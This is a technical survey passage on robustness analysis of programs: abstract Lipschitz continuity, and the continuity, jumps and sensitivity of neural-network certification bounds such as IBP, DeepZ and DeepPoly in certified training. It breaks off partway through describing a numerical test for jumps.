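Gazeau, Miller and Palamidessi (2012), in *A non-local method for robustness analysis of floating point programs*, consider a fixed Lipschitz constant too strong a requirement and continuity too weak, because a small change in the input of a continuous function can still change the output enormously. For the exponential function at x = 20, changing the input by 0.001 moves the output by about 485,000.

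Requiring a Lipschitz constant is too strong partly because computers round. Suppose a computer stores only multiples of 2⁻³² and rounds down, and a program divides its input by 16. The exact outputs for 1 and 1 − 2⁻³² differ by 2⁻³⁶, but after rounding they differ by 2⁻³², as much as the inputs do. Rounding therefore raises the smallest valid constant from 1/16 to 1.

Many programs also compute an answer only to a chosen precision e. An example program by Gazeau and colleagues inverts an increasing function g by raising y from 0 in steps of e until g(y) reaches the input. With g(y) = y and e = 0.1, the program returns 0.2 for the input 0.2, but 0.3 for the input 0.2001. Its output is always within 0.1 of the right answer, but the program has no Lipschitz constant because the output jumps.

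Their solution is to add a fixed tolerance τ. For any two inputs i and i′ that are at most some chosen distance apart, they require

|f(i) − f(i′)| ≤ k|i − i′| + τ.

The division program satisfies this with k = 1/16 and τ = 2⁻³². The inversion program satisfies it with τ = e and the Lipschitz constant of the exact inverse. Murray's certifier for neural networks makes a similar allowance.

Proving the property for a loop is difficult because individual steps may change abruptly even when the final result doesn't. Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths always visits the nearest remaining node, so a tiny change in one distance can alter the order of visits, but the length of the shortest path still changes very little. Gazeau and colleagues therefore state four conditions on the loop as a whole and prove them sufficient. They apply the method to Dijkstra's algorithm and to CORDIC, which pocket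 calculators use to compute cosines. For CORDIC, they prove the hardest condition by hand and do not claim that this would be easy to automate.

### Separating properties from distances

All these definitions compare a program's input and output values, but sometimes only a property of those values matters. *Abstract Lipschitz Continuity* (Campion, Mastroeni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple malware detector that counts how often the letter "a", standing for a malicious pattern, occurs in a file. The detector reports only the range the count falls in, such as 0–9 or 10–19. Reordering the file's bytes may take many edits, but it should not change the report.

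Abstract Lipschitz continuity (ALC) expresses such requirements by separately defining when two inputs have the same property and how far apart two properties are.

The first ingredient is an upper closure operator, which replaces a set of values with the set of all values that fit its description. Sign describes a set of integers by the signs that occur in it, so it turns {−3, −1} into the set of all negative integers and {0, 4} into the set of all non-negative integers. Int gives the smallest interval containing the set, so it turns {0, 1, 4} into {0, 1, 2, 3, 4}, written [0, 4]. Two sets have the same property if the operator gives the same result for both. Eight sets of integers share the interval [0, 4], since each must contain 0 and 4 and can contain any of 1, 2 and 3.

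An upper closure operator must meet three conditions. Its result contains the original set, so the description is sound. Adding elements to the set never removes any from the result. Applying the operator a second time changes nothing. Sign and Int both meet these conditions, but neither is more precise than the other. For {−1, 1}, Sign excludes 0 but allows 1,000, while Int excludes 1,000 but allows 0.

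The second ingredient is a pre-metric, a distance d that only has to satisfy d(x, x) = 0. It may be infinite, it may differ between the two directions, and it may be 0 for two different sets. The examples below use these pre-metrics:

- The inclusion distance from one set to another is the number of elements that the second set adds. It is infinite if the second set does not contain the first.
- The size distance is the difference between the numbers of elements.
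- The path-length distance on signs counts how many of the classes "negative", "zero" and "positive" the second set adds. It is infinite if the second set lacks a class that the first one has.

We combine the operator and the distance by applying the operator to both sets and then measuring the distance between the results. The inclusion distance from {0, 1, 4} to {−1, 2, 4} is infinite, but the distance between their intervals, [0, 4] and [−1, 4], is 1.

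Now let f be a program, viewed as a function that takes a set of inputs to the set of all outputs they can produce. Choose an operator η for the inputs and an operator ρ for the outputs. The program is k-ALC, for a finite constant k ≥ 0, if all input sets x and y satisfy

d_out(ρ(f(x)), ρ(f(y))) ≤ k · d_in(η(x), η(y)).

If x and y have the same property, the right-hand side is 0 for every k, so their outputs must be at distance 0.

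The malware detector is 10-ALC if η ignores the order of the bytes and the input distance counts edits. One edit changes the count by at most 1. At worst, the count rises from 9 to 10 and the report changes from 0–9 to 10–19, which raises its upper end by 10. With file length as the input property, no finite k is large enough, because a file of ten a's and a file of ten b's have the same length but different reports.

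### Signs and intervals on one program

Most of the examples by Campion and colleagues use one small program, R, which subtracts 1 from x if x is positive and adds 1 otherwise. R* repeats R any number of times, including zero, and collects every value that can result. Starting from 3, it collects {0, 1, 2, 3}, because x falls to 0 and then alternates between 0 and 1. In general, if the smallest input is a and the largest is b, the output contains all integers from min(a, 0) to max(b, 1).

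With intervals as the property and the inclusion distance, R* is 1-ALC on non-empty sets.

| Input intervals | Input distance | Output intervals | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 6] and [0, 7] | 3 | [0, 6] and [0, 7] | 1 |
| [−5, −2] and [−7, 0] | 4 | [−5, 1] and [−7, 1] | 2 |

The second output adds only integers that the second input also added, so the output distance cannot exceed the input distance.

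R* is also 1-ALC for signs, with the path-length distance. Its output includes all three signs if some input is negative, and only zero and positive numbers otherwise. Changing the input from {2} to {−1, 2} adds one sign to the input and one to the output.

With the size distance between intervals, however, R* has no Lipschitz constant. The sets {5} and {−5} have the same size, so their distance is 0, but their outputs [0, 5] and [−5, 1] have six and seven elements.

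A single step of R is not ALC on intervals, even with the inclusion distance. The sets {−1, 1} and {−1, 0, 1} have the same interval, but R maps the first to {0} and the second to {0, 1}, which have different intervals. The repeated program can thus be ALC even when one step of it is not.

### Precision of an analysis

The failure of R shows how ALC relates to the precision of a program analysis. An analysis with operator ρ first replaces the input x with ρ(x). The most precise sound result it can then reach is ρ(f(ρ(x))), called the best correct approximation. The approximation is complete if this always equals ρ(f(x)), so that abstracting the input loses no precision. It is partially complete with tolerance τ if the distance from ρ(f(x)) to ρ(f(ρ(x))) never exceeds τ. When f is R and x is {−1, 1}, ρ(f(x)) is [0, 0] and ρ(f(ρ(x))) is [0, 1], a loss of 1.

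Campion and colleagues prove that ALC rules out this loss under three conditions:

- The operator ρ and the distance are the same for inputs and outputs.
- f is monotone, meaning that a larger input set never gives a smaller output set. Every program in their language is monotone.
- The distance respects inclusion. If x lies inside y and y inside z, neither the distance from x to y nor the distance from y to z exceeds the distance from x to z.

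If f is then ALC for some finite k, its best correct approximation is partially complete with tolerance 0. The approximation is fully complete if only equal abstract sets are at distance 0. The proof relies on x and ρ(x) having the same property, so their outputs must be at distance 0.

An existing analyser may abstract its inputs with a different operator from the one for which we can prove ALC. Suppose f satisfies k-ALC for η₁, but the analyser uses η₂. Let D be the largest distance, measured through η₁, between an input and its η₂-abstraction. The loss is then at most kD, provided f is monotone and the output distance respects inclusion.

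This limit can be loose. For example, a parity analysis replaces {2} with the set of all even integers. When integers are classified by sign, this adds the classes "zero" and "negative", so D = 2. R* has k = 1 for signs, which limits the loss to 2, but the true loss is never more than 1. If η₂ is at least as precise as η₁, then D = 0 and the analysis loses nothing as measured by the output distance.

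### Secrecy and robustness

A program satisfies abstract non-interference, a security property, if inputs with the same property η always give outputs with the same property ρ. An observer who sees only ρ of the output then learns nothing about the input beyond η. ALC implies abstract non-interference for the same η and ρ if the output distance is 0 only between equal sets. Without that condition, ALC still implies a partial version, in which inputs at distance 0 give outputs at distance at most τ, for every τ ≥ 0. Neither result requires f to be monotone.

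If a security policy uses η₂ but we know k-ALC for η₁, the limit on the output distance is 2kD, because both inputs have to move to their common abstraction. This argument requires the output distance to be symmetric and satisfy the triangle inequality, and the policy's input distance to be 0 only between equal sets.

Abstract robustness applies to classifiers when some errors do not matter. An analyst who doesn't mind a network confusing cars with trucks can choose a function ρ that maps both labels to the same group. The classifier f is abstractly robust at radius ε if ρ(f(x)) = ρ(f(x′)) for any two inputs x and x′ at distance at most ε.

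This corresponds to ALC with k = 0, no abstraction of the input, and an output distance that is 0 only between equal sets. Under these conditions, 0-ALC is equivalent to abstract robustness at every finite radius. (Campion and colleagues set 0 · ∞ = ∞, so that inputs at infinite distance impose no constraint.)

0-ALC is in general a stronger requirement than robustness at one fixed radius. R* is an example when we compare inputs by the inclusion distance between their intervals and outputs by their sign. That distance is always a whole number or infinity, so at radius 0.5 we only compare inputs with the same interval. These always give the same signs, so R* is robust at that radius. But {0} and {−1, 0} are at distance 1, and only the second leads to negative outputs, so R* is not 0-ALC. R* is 1-ALC but not robust at radius 1, so ALC with a positive constant does not guarantee robustness.

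For image classifiers, the two requirements coincide because both are far too strong. If pixel values can be any numbers from 0 to 1, ten steps of size 0.1 in the maximum norm are enough to get from any image to any other. A classifier that is robust at radius 0.1 around every image must keep the same label at each step, so it gives all images the same label. Choosing a larger k does not help as long as the outputs are labels. If different labels are at least 1 apart, images closer than 1/k must share a label, so a chain of steps shorter than 1/k again shows that all images have the same label.

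A robustness certificate avoids the problem because it covers only the ball around one image. Campion and colleagues define ALC for all inputs at once and leave a local version to future work.

### Rules for sequence, choice and iteration

Campion and colleagues prove ALC for a whole program by combining the constants of its basic commands, which are assignments, tests and a command that does nothing. The constants of these basic commands need separate proofs. A test such as "x < 0?" keeps the values that pass and discards the rest, so an if statement is a choice between two sequences, one beginning with the test and the other with its negation.

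**Sequence.** Suppose the first program has constant k₁ with output operator ρ, and the second has constant k₂ with input operator η. For ordinary Lipschitz functions the constants simply multiply. Here we also need a number t such that

d(η(x), η(y)) ≤ t · d(ρ(x), ρ(y)) for all x and y.

The sequence then has constant k₁tk₂. If η = ρ, then t = 1.

When the operators do not match, there may be no finite t. In the program "x := x + 2; R*", the first step is 1-ALC from parity to parity, because adding 2 never changes whether a number is even or odd. R* is 1-ALC from sign to sign, so its bound depends on the sign of its input, which parity does not determine. For example, {2} and {−4} have the same parity, and the first step turns them into {4} and {−2}. R* then produces {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {−2, −1, 0, 1}, and only the second contains negative numbers. The input distance is 0 but the output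 distance is not, so the sequence is not k-ALC from parity to sign for any k.

A weakening rule lets us change the operators before combining two programs. We can replace the input operator if the old input distance is never more than t times the new one, for some t. The constant is then multiplied by t. The rule for the output operator is similar. In the parity example, no finite factor would be large enough.

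The output of a choice is the union of its two branches' outputs. The abstraction of a union can contain values that belong to neither part. For example, the interval abstraction of {0} ∪ {4} also contains 1, 2 and 3. The rule for choice therefore needs a bound on the distance between two unions in terms of the distances between their parts. We can add the two distances if they count elements or classes of a suitable operator such as Sign, and the larger of the two is enough if they measure how far the ends of an interval move.

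Campion and colleagues apply the rule to a ReLU written as a program, with signs as the property:

(x < 0?; x := 0) or (x ≥ 0?; do nothing).

The rule adds the constants of the two branches, which are both 1, and gives 2. The smallest valid constant is 1, because a new sign class in the input can change the output of only one branch.

**Iteration.** Repeating a program P any number of times gives the union of its outputs after 0, 1, 2 and more rounds. If η = ρ and P has constant k, these rounds have constants 1, k, k² and so on. If the distance requires adding these constants, the overall constant is 1/(1 − k) for k < 1 and infinite otherwise. If their maximum is enough, the overall constant is 1 for any k ≤ 1. The rule also requires that, for any two increasing sequences of sets, the distance between their limits is at most the supremum of the distances between corresponding sets.

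For the program "x := x/4", with the distance between intervals measured by how far their ends move, k = 1/4. Taking the maximum gives a constant of 1 for the repeated program, which is the best possible, while adding gives 4/3.

A second iteration rule applies when we know that only the first m rounds matter. For example, the program "x > 0?; x := −x", with signs as the property, has constant 1, so the sum over infinitely many rounds is infinite. However, the first round leaves only negative numbers, which the test discards in the second, so the sum stops at 1 + 1 = 2. No smaller constant is valid.

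### Obstacles for neural networks

Campion and colleagues present no tool or experiments, and they leave automatic inference of constants to future work. Their proof about a neural-network component covers one ReLU with one variable. A few small calculations show several obstacles to applying their rules to a real network.

The rules work poorly for tests when the property is an interval. The sets {−1, 3} and {−1, 0, 1, 2, 3} have the same interval, but "x > 0?" reduces them to {3} and {1, 2, 3}, whose intervals differ. The test therefore has no finite constant, and neither does any derivation that uses it. Treating the ReLU as a single basic command avoids this problem. It maps the interval from a to b to the interval from max(0, a) to max(0, b). Changing a or b changes the corresponding output endpoint by at most the same amount, so the ReLU's constant is 1.

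Affine layers cause a more serious problem. Suppose a unit computes x₁ + x₂, and the property of a set of inputs is its box, with one interval for each variable. The set containing only (0, 0) and (1, −1) has the same box as the rectangle with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0. The sum is always 0 on the first set but ranges from −1 to 1 on the second. So even this one unit is not ALC from boxes to intervals for any k, if the distance used separates [0, 0] from [−1, 1].

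This is consistent with the continuity of IBP. ALC concerns the network's exact outputs on input sets of any shape, whereas IBP takes only boxes as input. IBP has a Lipschitz constant that bounds how far the endpoints of the output intervals move when the endpoints of the input intervals move.

The tighter abstractions do not fit the definition, because an upper closure operator must return the smallest description that contains a given set. DeepZ uses zonotopes, and some sets have no smallest zonotope that contains them. For example, two squares, one rotated by 45 degrees, can overlap in a triangle. Squares are zonotopes, so the smallest zonotope containing the triangle would have to lie inside both squares, which means it would have to be the triangle itself. But a triangle is not a zonotope, because every zonotope is symmetric about its centre.

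DeepPoly has a similar difficulty at an unstable ReLU, where the lower bounds r ≥ 0 and r ≥ v are both correct and neither implies the other. Campion and colleagues give convex polyhedra as an example without a best abstraction, and suggest extending ALC to weaker kinds of abstraction that would include them.

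## Checking how the bounds respond to a small change of the weights

Certified training updates the weights θ by gradient descent, but the gradient can't be used to predict the loss beyond a jump in its value.

Suppose that x ranges over [−1, 1] and that the margin is ReLU(x + w) + 1 + w/2, where w is the only trainable parameter. For w between −1 and 1, the true worst-case margin is 1 + w/2, so raising w makes the network more robust. At w = −0.1, DeepPoly's bound equals this margin, 0.95, and its slope with respect to w is 1/2. Going by this slope, a step to w = 0.1 should raise the bound to 1.05. The true worst-case margin does rise to 1.05, but DeepPoly changes its lower line for the ReLU from slope 0 to slope 1, and its bound falls to 0.15. With one rival class, the cross-entropy computed from the bound rises from 0.33 to 0.62, although the network has become more robust.

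Jumps would be harmless if training could always find the best weights. Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one abstraction is strictly tighter than another, its best possible weights certify at least as many images from any fixed set. This holds because, at the weights where the looser abstraction certifies the most images, the tighter one certifies all of those images too. With a perfect optimiser, hBox would therefore do at least as well as IBP, so a worse result after training with hBox probably comes from the optimisation.

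Jovanović and colleagues also show gradient descent failing on a discontinuous bound, using a network with one input, two hidden layers of ten units and random integer weights from −4 to 4. They used gradient descent to adjust the first-layer weights and raise the lower bound of one output. The DeepPoly bound had a higher maximum than the IBP bound, but gradient descent on DeepPoly crossed a jump and settled at a lower value than it did on IBP. They sampled several networks and picked the one that best illustrated the problem, so we can't infer from this example how often it happens.

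### Two jumps in a network with one weight

Their minimal example has an input x in [−1, 1], two hidden units that both compute ReLU(x + w), and two outputs. The output z₁ is the first unit's value plus 1, and z₂ is the second unit's value minus the first's. Changing w shifts the interval that enters the ReLUs, as moving the centre c did in the one-input example above. The DeepPoly lower bound on z₁ is therefore 1 when w is between −1 and 0 and equals w when w is between 0 and 1, so it drops from 1 to 0 as w increases past 0.

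Balauca and colleagues treat this curve as a loss to minimise. Starting at w = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.2, gradient descent moves to 0.3, 0.1 and then −0.1. The value falls from 0.5 to 0.1 and then jumps to 1, where the slope is 0 and descent stops. Certified training is instead meant to raise lower bounds on margins, so it would move w upwards from 0.5, away from the jump. The jump becomes a problem when another part of the loss pushes w from below 0 to above it, as the term w/2 did in the example with one rival class.

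The hBox jump appears in z₂, whose true value is always 0. The lower bounds on z₂ are as follows.

| w | IBP | hBox | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.375 | −0.5 |
| 0.99 | −1.99 | −1.99 | −0.00995 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The hBox column shows the same jump as the earlier example with a moving centre. Just before the jump, at w = 0.99, the bound −(1 + w) has slope −1. Gradient ascent on this bound therefore lowers w, although raising w by 0.01 would improve the bound by 1.99. If the ascent continues, the bound reaches 0 only at w = −1, where both units output 0 for every input.

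### Finding the possible jumps

Each abstraction describes a ReLU's output by a lower and an upper limit that depend on its input v and on the bounds l and u. The abstraction can jump only where the rule for these limits changes, so it is enough to compare the rules on both sides of each change. The changes occur at u = 0 and l = 0, where the ReLU switches between stable and unstable, and at −l = u, where DeepPoly changes its lower slope.

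| Abstraction | At u = 0 | At −l = u | At l = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | rules agree | no change of rule | rules agree |
| hBox | rules agree | no change of rule | 0 ≤ r ≤ u becomes r = v |
| DeepZ | rules agree | no change of rule | rules agree |
| DeepPoly | rules agree | r ≥ 0 becomes r ≥ v | rules agree |

CROWN-IBP (R) has the same row as DeepPoly and its bounds also jump, even though its l and u come from IBP and vary continuously with the weights. In the first hidden layer, the jumps occur at the same weights for both methods because both compute the same l and u there. In deeper layers, IBP gives wider bounds, so the jumps can occur at different weights.

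An output doesn't always jump where the rules differ. DeepPoly changes its lower slope at w = 0 for both units in the example, but its bound on z₂ is −1 with either slope.

The check also shows that DeepPoly remains discontinuous even if we use the same lower line for every unstable ReLU, so that the slope never switches. If we always use r ≥ 0, the constraint changes abruptly to r = v at l = 0. If we always use r ≥ v, it changes abruptly to r = 0 at u = 0. Jovanović and colleagues tried both variants and found that each was slightly looser than DeepPoly and still discontinuous.

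Removing these new jumps requires loosening the rule for stable ReLUs. In the variant with r ≥ 0, a ReLU with l > 0 gets the constant lower limit r ≥ l, which agrees with r ≥ 0 when l = 0. In the variant with r ≥ v, a ReLU that always outputs 0 gets the lower limit r ≥ v, although v is negative. The r ≥ 0 variant remains tighter than IBP in practice, while the r ≥ v variant becomes too loose to be useful.

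DeepPoly's switching point for a first-layer unit depends on the image as well as the weights, so the jumps occur at different places in weight space for different training images. If a step crosses a jump for only one image in a batch of 100, the average loss jumps by a hundredth as much as that image's loss.

### Why IBP and DeepZ are continuous

IBP computes every bound from the weights and the incoming bounds using sums, products and maxima. Because these operations and their compositions are continuous, each bound is a continuous function of the weights.

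DeepZ needs more care because its slope λ is a quotient. Jovanović and colleagues follow the backsubstitution step by step in their proof. When a unit's coefficient changes sign, backsubstitution switches between that unit's upper and lower lines, but the coefficient is 0 at that point, so neither line contributes to the bound. The only other critical points are those where a ReLU changes stability.

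We can avoid tracking the signs by describing every output that DeepZ allows with one formula. An unstable ReLU's output lies between two parallel lines, so we can write it as

r = λv + th, with h = −λl and 0 ≤ t ≤ 1.

The number h is the vertical distance between the lines, and t specifies where r lies between them. For stable ReLUs we set h = 0, with λ = 1 if the ReLU passes its input on and λ = 0 if it outputs zero. There are two limits to check:

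- As l rises to 0 with u > 0, λ = u/(u − l) tends to u/u = 1 and h tends to 0. The formula approaches r = v.
- As u falls to 0 with l < 0, λ tends to 0/(−l) = 0, and h tends to 0 as well. The formula approaches r = 0.

If l and u both tend to 0, λ may have no limit. This can happen when all of a unit's incoming weights and its bias shrink to zero. The output still tends to 0, because v lies between l and u, λ is at most 1, and h is at most u.

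So, layer by layer, every value in the network is a continuous function of the weights, the input's position in the ball and the fractions t. The position and the fractions range over a fixed cube, so the minimum over that cube varies continuously with the weights, as with the exact worst-case margin. This proves the claim for DeepZ.

### Sensitivity

A continuous bound can still curve so much that its slope poorly predicts how it changes, even over a short step. Jovanović and colleagues introduced sensitivity to describe this. They take the gradient G of an output bound with respect to the first-layer weights W₁, replace W₁ with W₁ + δG and keep all other weights fixed. Every bound in the network is then a function of δ alone.

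A rational function is a quotient p(δ)/q(δ) of two polynomials. It has degree at most N if both polynomials do. The sensitivity of an abstraction is the degree N that suffices to express the output bounds as rational functions of δ in the worst case. The formula for a bound can change when a ReLU changes stability or a coefficient changes sign, so the degree refers to each piece of the bound between such changes.

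IBP and hBox have sensitivity 1. The first affine layer depends linearly on its weights, so its bounds have degree 1. Later affine layers have fixed weights and only form weighted sums of these expressions, so the degree stays at 1. IBP's ReLU rule either keeps a bound or replaces it with 0. hBox replaces an unstable ReLU with the limits 0 and u, where u also has degree 1. Both abstractions therefore give output bounds that are piecewise linear in δ.

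In DeepZ, the slope λ = u/(u − l) raises the degree. Let M be the number of units in each hidden layer. Jovanović and colleagues count as follows:

1. After the first affine layer, v, l and u have degree 1, and so does λ. The products λv and λl in the ReLU rule have degree 2.
2. The next affine layer adds M such expressions. Putting M fractions of degree N over a common denominator can give degree MN, so the degree is now 2M.
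3. At any later ReLU layer, suppose the bounds have degree N. If u = a/b and l = c/d, then λ = ad/(ad − bc), which has degree 2N. Multiplying by an expression of degree N gives 3N.
4. The affine layer that follows multiplies the degree by M again, so each block of a ReLU layer and an affine layer multiplies it by 3M.

Let B be the number of these later blocks, which is one less than the number of hidden layers. The sensitivity of DeepZ is then

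2M · (3M)^B = 2 · 3^B · M^(B+1).

DeepPoly has the same upper line and therefore the same result. Its lower slope is 0 or 1 and does not raise the degree.

In CROWN-IBP (R), l and u come from IBP and always have degree 1, so λ has degree 1 in every layer. A later ReLU layer raises the degree from N to N + 1, and the next affine layer multiplies this by M. Starting from 2M, after B blocks the degree is

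2M^(B+1) + M^B + … + M,

which grows in proportion to M^(B+1) for large M.

With M = 2 and B = 1, the degree goes from 4 to 12 to 24 for DeepZ and DeepPoly, and from 4 to 5 to 10 for CROWN-IBP (R). The five-layer dense network in Jovanović and colleagues' experiments has four hidden layers, so B = 3. With M = 400, the width of its widest layer, the degree is about 1.4 × 10¹² for DeepZ and DeepPoly and 5.1 × 10¹⁰ for CROWN-IBP (R).

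### A lower count of the degree

Jovanović and colleagues point out that their values for these three abstractions are upper limits. A more careful count lowers them considerably. Take two first-layer units and write D₁ and D₂ for their widths u − l. The sum of their lower lines is

u₁v₁/D₁ + u₂v₂/D₂ = (u₁v₁D₂ + u₂v₂D₁)/(D₁D₂).

The numerator has degree 3 and the denominator has degree 2, whereas the rule for adding fractions allows for degree 4.

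The saving is larger in deeper layers, because all bounds in a layer can share a denominator, which cancels in λ = u/(u − l). If the numerators have degree n, each of the M slopes in the layer introduces one new denominator of degree n. The degree in the next layer is then at most n + Mn = (M + 1)n. The degree starts at 1 and there are B + 1 hidden layers, so DeepZ and DeepPoly have degree at most (M + 1)^(B+1).

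In CROWN-IBP (R), every new denominator has degree 1. There are (B + 1)M of them, one for each hidden unit, and the total is at most (B + 1)M + 1.

| Network | Abstraction | Published limit | Lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| M = 2, B = 1 | DeepZ, DeepPoly | 24 | 9 |
| M = 2, B = 1 | CROWN-IBP (R) | 10 | 5 |
| M = 400, B = 3 | DeepZ, DeepPoly | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| M = 400, B = 3 | CROWN-IBP (R) | 5.1 × 10¹⁰ | 1,601 |
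| Layers of 400, 200, 100 and 100 units | DeepZ, DeepPoly | 4.3 × 10¹⁰ | 8.2 × 10⁸ |
| Layers of 400, 200, 100 and 100 units | CROWN-IBP (R) | 1.6 × 10⁹ | 801 |

The last two rows use the actual layer sizes of the five-layer network in both counts. The limit still grows exponentially with depth for DeepZ and DeepPoly, but only in proportion to the number of hidden units for CROWN-IBP (R). The published formulas put CROWN-IBP (R) close to DeepZ, within a factor of about 3^B, while the lower count gives a much larger gap between them.

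Only unstable ReLUs contribute to the limit, because stable ones have a constant slope of 0 or 1. If each of the four hidden layers has ten unstable ReLUs, the limit is 11⁴ = 14,641 for DeepZ and DeepPoly, and 41 for CROWN-IBP (R).

### What a high degree means for training

Jovanović and colleagues argue that a high degree produces more local optima and saddle points where gradient descent can get stuck, citing results from optimisation theory that high-degree polynomials and rational functions are hard to optimise. They also show a small network on which gradient descent on the DeepZ bound stops at a poor local maximum. IBP is looser than DeepZ at every δ shown, but gradient descent on IBP reaches a higher value. They again chose the network from several because it illustrated the effect best. Balauca and colleagues go further and interpret sensitivity as the number of local minima.

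The degree only limits this number. A rational function of degree N that is not constant has at most 2N − 2 points where its slope is 0, and it may have none. For example, let a single unit compute ReLU((1 + δ)x + 1/2) + 1 for x in [−1, 1]. While the ReLU is unstable, the DeepZ lower bound is

1 − (1 + δ)/2 + 1/(8(1 + δ)).

This bound has degree 2 but falls steadily as δ grows, so it has no local optimum. Its degree also depends on the coefficients. If we replace the offset 1/2 with 0, the last term vanishes and the bound becomes linear.

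A sensitivity of 1 doesn't rule out local optima either, because a curve made of straight pieces can zigzag. Take a fixed input x = 1, a radius of 0 and one first-layer unit with output r = ReLU(wx). Let the second layer compute ReLU(r), ReLU(r − 1), ReLU(r − 2) and so on, and let the output be

ReLU(r) − 2 ReLU(r − 1) + 2 ReLU(r − 2) − 2 ReLU(r − 3) + …

As w rises from 0, the output repeatedly climbs to 1 and falls to 0. Every two additional units in the second layer add another peak. IBP is exact at radius 0, so its bound has the same peaks. The network itself causes them, so a tighter abstraction could not remove them.

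The definition also leaves out most of the weights, because Jovanović and colleagues move only the first layer to keep the calculation manageable. Training changes all layers at once. If every affine layer shifts in proportion to δ, each one can raise the degree of the IBP bounds in δ by 1, so a five-layer network can reach degree 5. The network's own output at a fixed input has the same degree, so IBP still adds no curvature of this kind beyond the network's own.

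Sensitivity therefore shows only that the quotients in DeepZ and DeepPoly allow far more complicated curves than IBP does between two changes of formula. A particular loss may not have such a curve, because its shape also depends on the coefficients, which the degree doesn't include.

### Smoothness of the loss

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, explain the difficulty through the gradient instead of the degree. They use a theorem about gradient descent to show that the loss falls more reliably if the gradient changes little from one step to the next, and a theorem about abstractions to bound how much the gradient can change.

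Certified training usually starts with a radius near 0 and raises it gradually to the target ε. A step therefore follows the gradient for the current, smaller radius, although the aim is to lower the loss at the target radius. Let L be the loss at the target radius, φ the angle between the two gradients and u the direction of the current gradient, scaled to length 1. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L at some point between the old weights θₜ and the new weights θₜ₊₁. For step sizes in a suitable range, the theorem states

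L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ) · (1 − (μ/2) · cos²φ / ‖Hu‖),

where μ is a positive constant no larger than ‖∇L‖²/(2L). The length ‖Hu‖ measures how fast the gradient changes along the step. The smaller it is, the larger the guaranteed reduction.

Lee's conference slides give a simpler version for standard training, L(θₜ₊₁) ≤ L(θₜ)(1 − α/γₜ), under conditions that the slides do not specify. Here α is a positive constant and γₜ is the length of the change in the gradient divided by the length of the gradient. With α = 0.1, the bound guarantees a 20% reduction in the loss when γₜ = 0.5, but only 5% when γₜ = 2.

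To connect this with abstractions, Lee and colleagues write the upper bound on each rival's score minus the correct class's score as

s = g·x + ε‖g‖₁ + b.

This is the final linear expression from backsubstitution, evaluated at the worst point of the ball. The vector g contains the coefficients of the inputs, ‖g‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values and b is the constant term. Lee and colleagues call g the relaxed gradient approximation, because it stands in for the network's gradient with respect to its input. IBP discards the dependence on the input, so g = 0 and the bound equals b.

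The theorem about abstractions makes two assumptions. The gradient of b with respect to the weights must be Lipschitz continuous, so that it changes by at most a constant times the change in the weights. The class probabilities computed from the bounds must be Lipschitz continuous as well. Lee and colleagues describe these as mild assumptions for two consecutive steps of training. If no input has a norm above A, the change in the gradient of the loss between weights θ₁ and θ₂ is then at most the average, over the training data, of the largest value among the classes of

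2ε‖∇g‖ + A‖∇g(θ₂) − ∇g(θ₁)‖ + K‖θ₂ − θ₁‖.

All gradients are with respect to the weights, and K combines the constants from the two assumptions with the size of the gradient of s. For IBP, g is always 0, so only the last term remains, and it shrinks in proportion to the step. For other abstractions, the term 2ε‖∇g‖ can remain no matter how small the step is. One reason is that the absolute values in ‖g‖₁ have a kink wherever a coefficient changes sign.

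The theorem gives an upper limit for each method, so a method with a higher limit doesn't necessarily have gradients that change more. The constant K can also differ between methods. IBP puts its entire bound into b, so everything that makes its gradient change contributes to K.

### Objections to the smoothness theory

Jovanović and colleagues object that hBox, DeepPoly and CROWN-IBP (R) violate the Lipschitz assumptions because they are discontinuous, and that the theory therefore cannot explain how they behave in training. The one-weight network confirms this for DeepPoly. For the margin ReLU(x + w) + 1 on [−1, 1], DeepPoly gives g = 0 and b = −1 when w is between −1 and 0, and g = −1 and b = −1 − w when w is between 0 and 1. As w passes 0, the slope of b in w jumps from 0 to −1, which violates the assumption about b. The bound s jumps from −1 to 0, so the class probabilities computed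 from it also jump.

IBP is continuous, but it does not fully satisfy the assumptions either. Its lower bound on the same margin is 1 + max(0, w − 1), whose slope changes from 0 to 1 at w = 1. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) makes the general point that the gradient of an ordinary ReLU network with respect to its weights exists almost everywhere but is discontinuous wherever a unit switches on or off. A Lipschitz condition on the gradient, or a limit on the second derivatives, therefore cannot hold for all weights. The theorem about gradient descent has the same problem, because it uses second derivatives of the loss between two steps.

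One possible repair is to borrow an assumption from *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025), that for ReLU networks the gradient changes by at most L‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + C, where the constant C allows for abrupt changes at the kinks. If we assume the same about b, the limit on the change in the loss gradient also gains a constant C. A step, however small, then no longer guarantees a small change in IBP's gradient, but the terms with g are still absent.

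Comparing the slopes of the two bounds on the same margin supports this weaker version. As w rises from −2 to 2, the slope of the IBP bound changes once, from 0 to 1. The slope of the DeepZ bound drops from 0 to −1 at w = −1 and then climbs steadily to 1 at w = 1. Each bound has one kink, where its slope jumps by 1, but the DeepZ slope changes by 3 in total and the IBP slope by only 1. Because the DeepZ slope is negative for w between −1 and 0, gradient ascent on that bound lowers w until the ReLU always outputs 0, although the true worst-case margin is 1 throughout.

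For discontinuous abstractions, adding a constant to the gradient condition is not enough. Suppose a loss has slope 1 on both sides of a jump. The gradient is the same before and after a step across the jump, so a measure based on gradient changes would indicate perfect smoothness even if the loss doubled. Lee and colleagues also measured how much the loss itself varies along the gradient direction. That measurement doesn't depend on their assumptions and can detect a jump that does not appear in the gradients.

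## Measuring jumps and sensitivity, and what they explain about training

In a network with thousands of units, nobody can list the jumps by hand, so Jovanović and colleagues search for them numerically. Their test works on any abstraction because it needs only the values of a bound at different weights.

1. Choose an image, a radius and one output. Compute the lower bound on that output and its gradient G with respect to the first-layer weights W₁.
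2. Compute the same bound at 500 weight settings along the line W₁ + δG, keeping all other weights fixed.
3. Take the absolute difference between each value and the next, which gives 499 differences.
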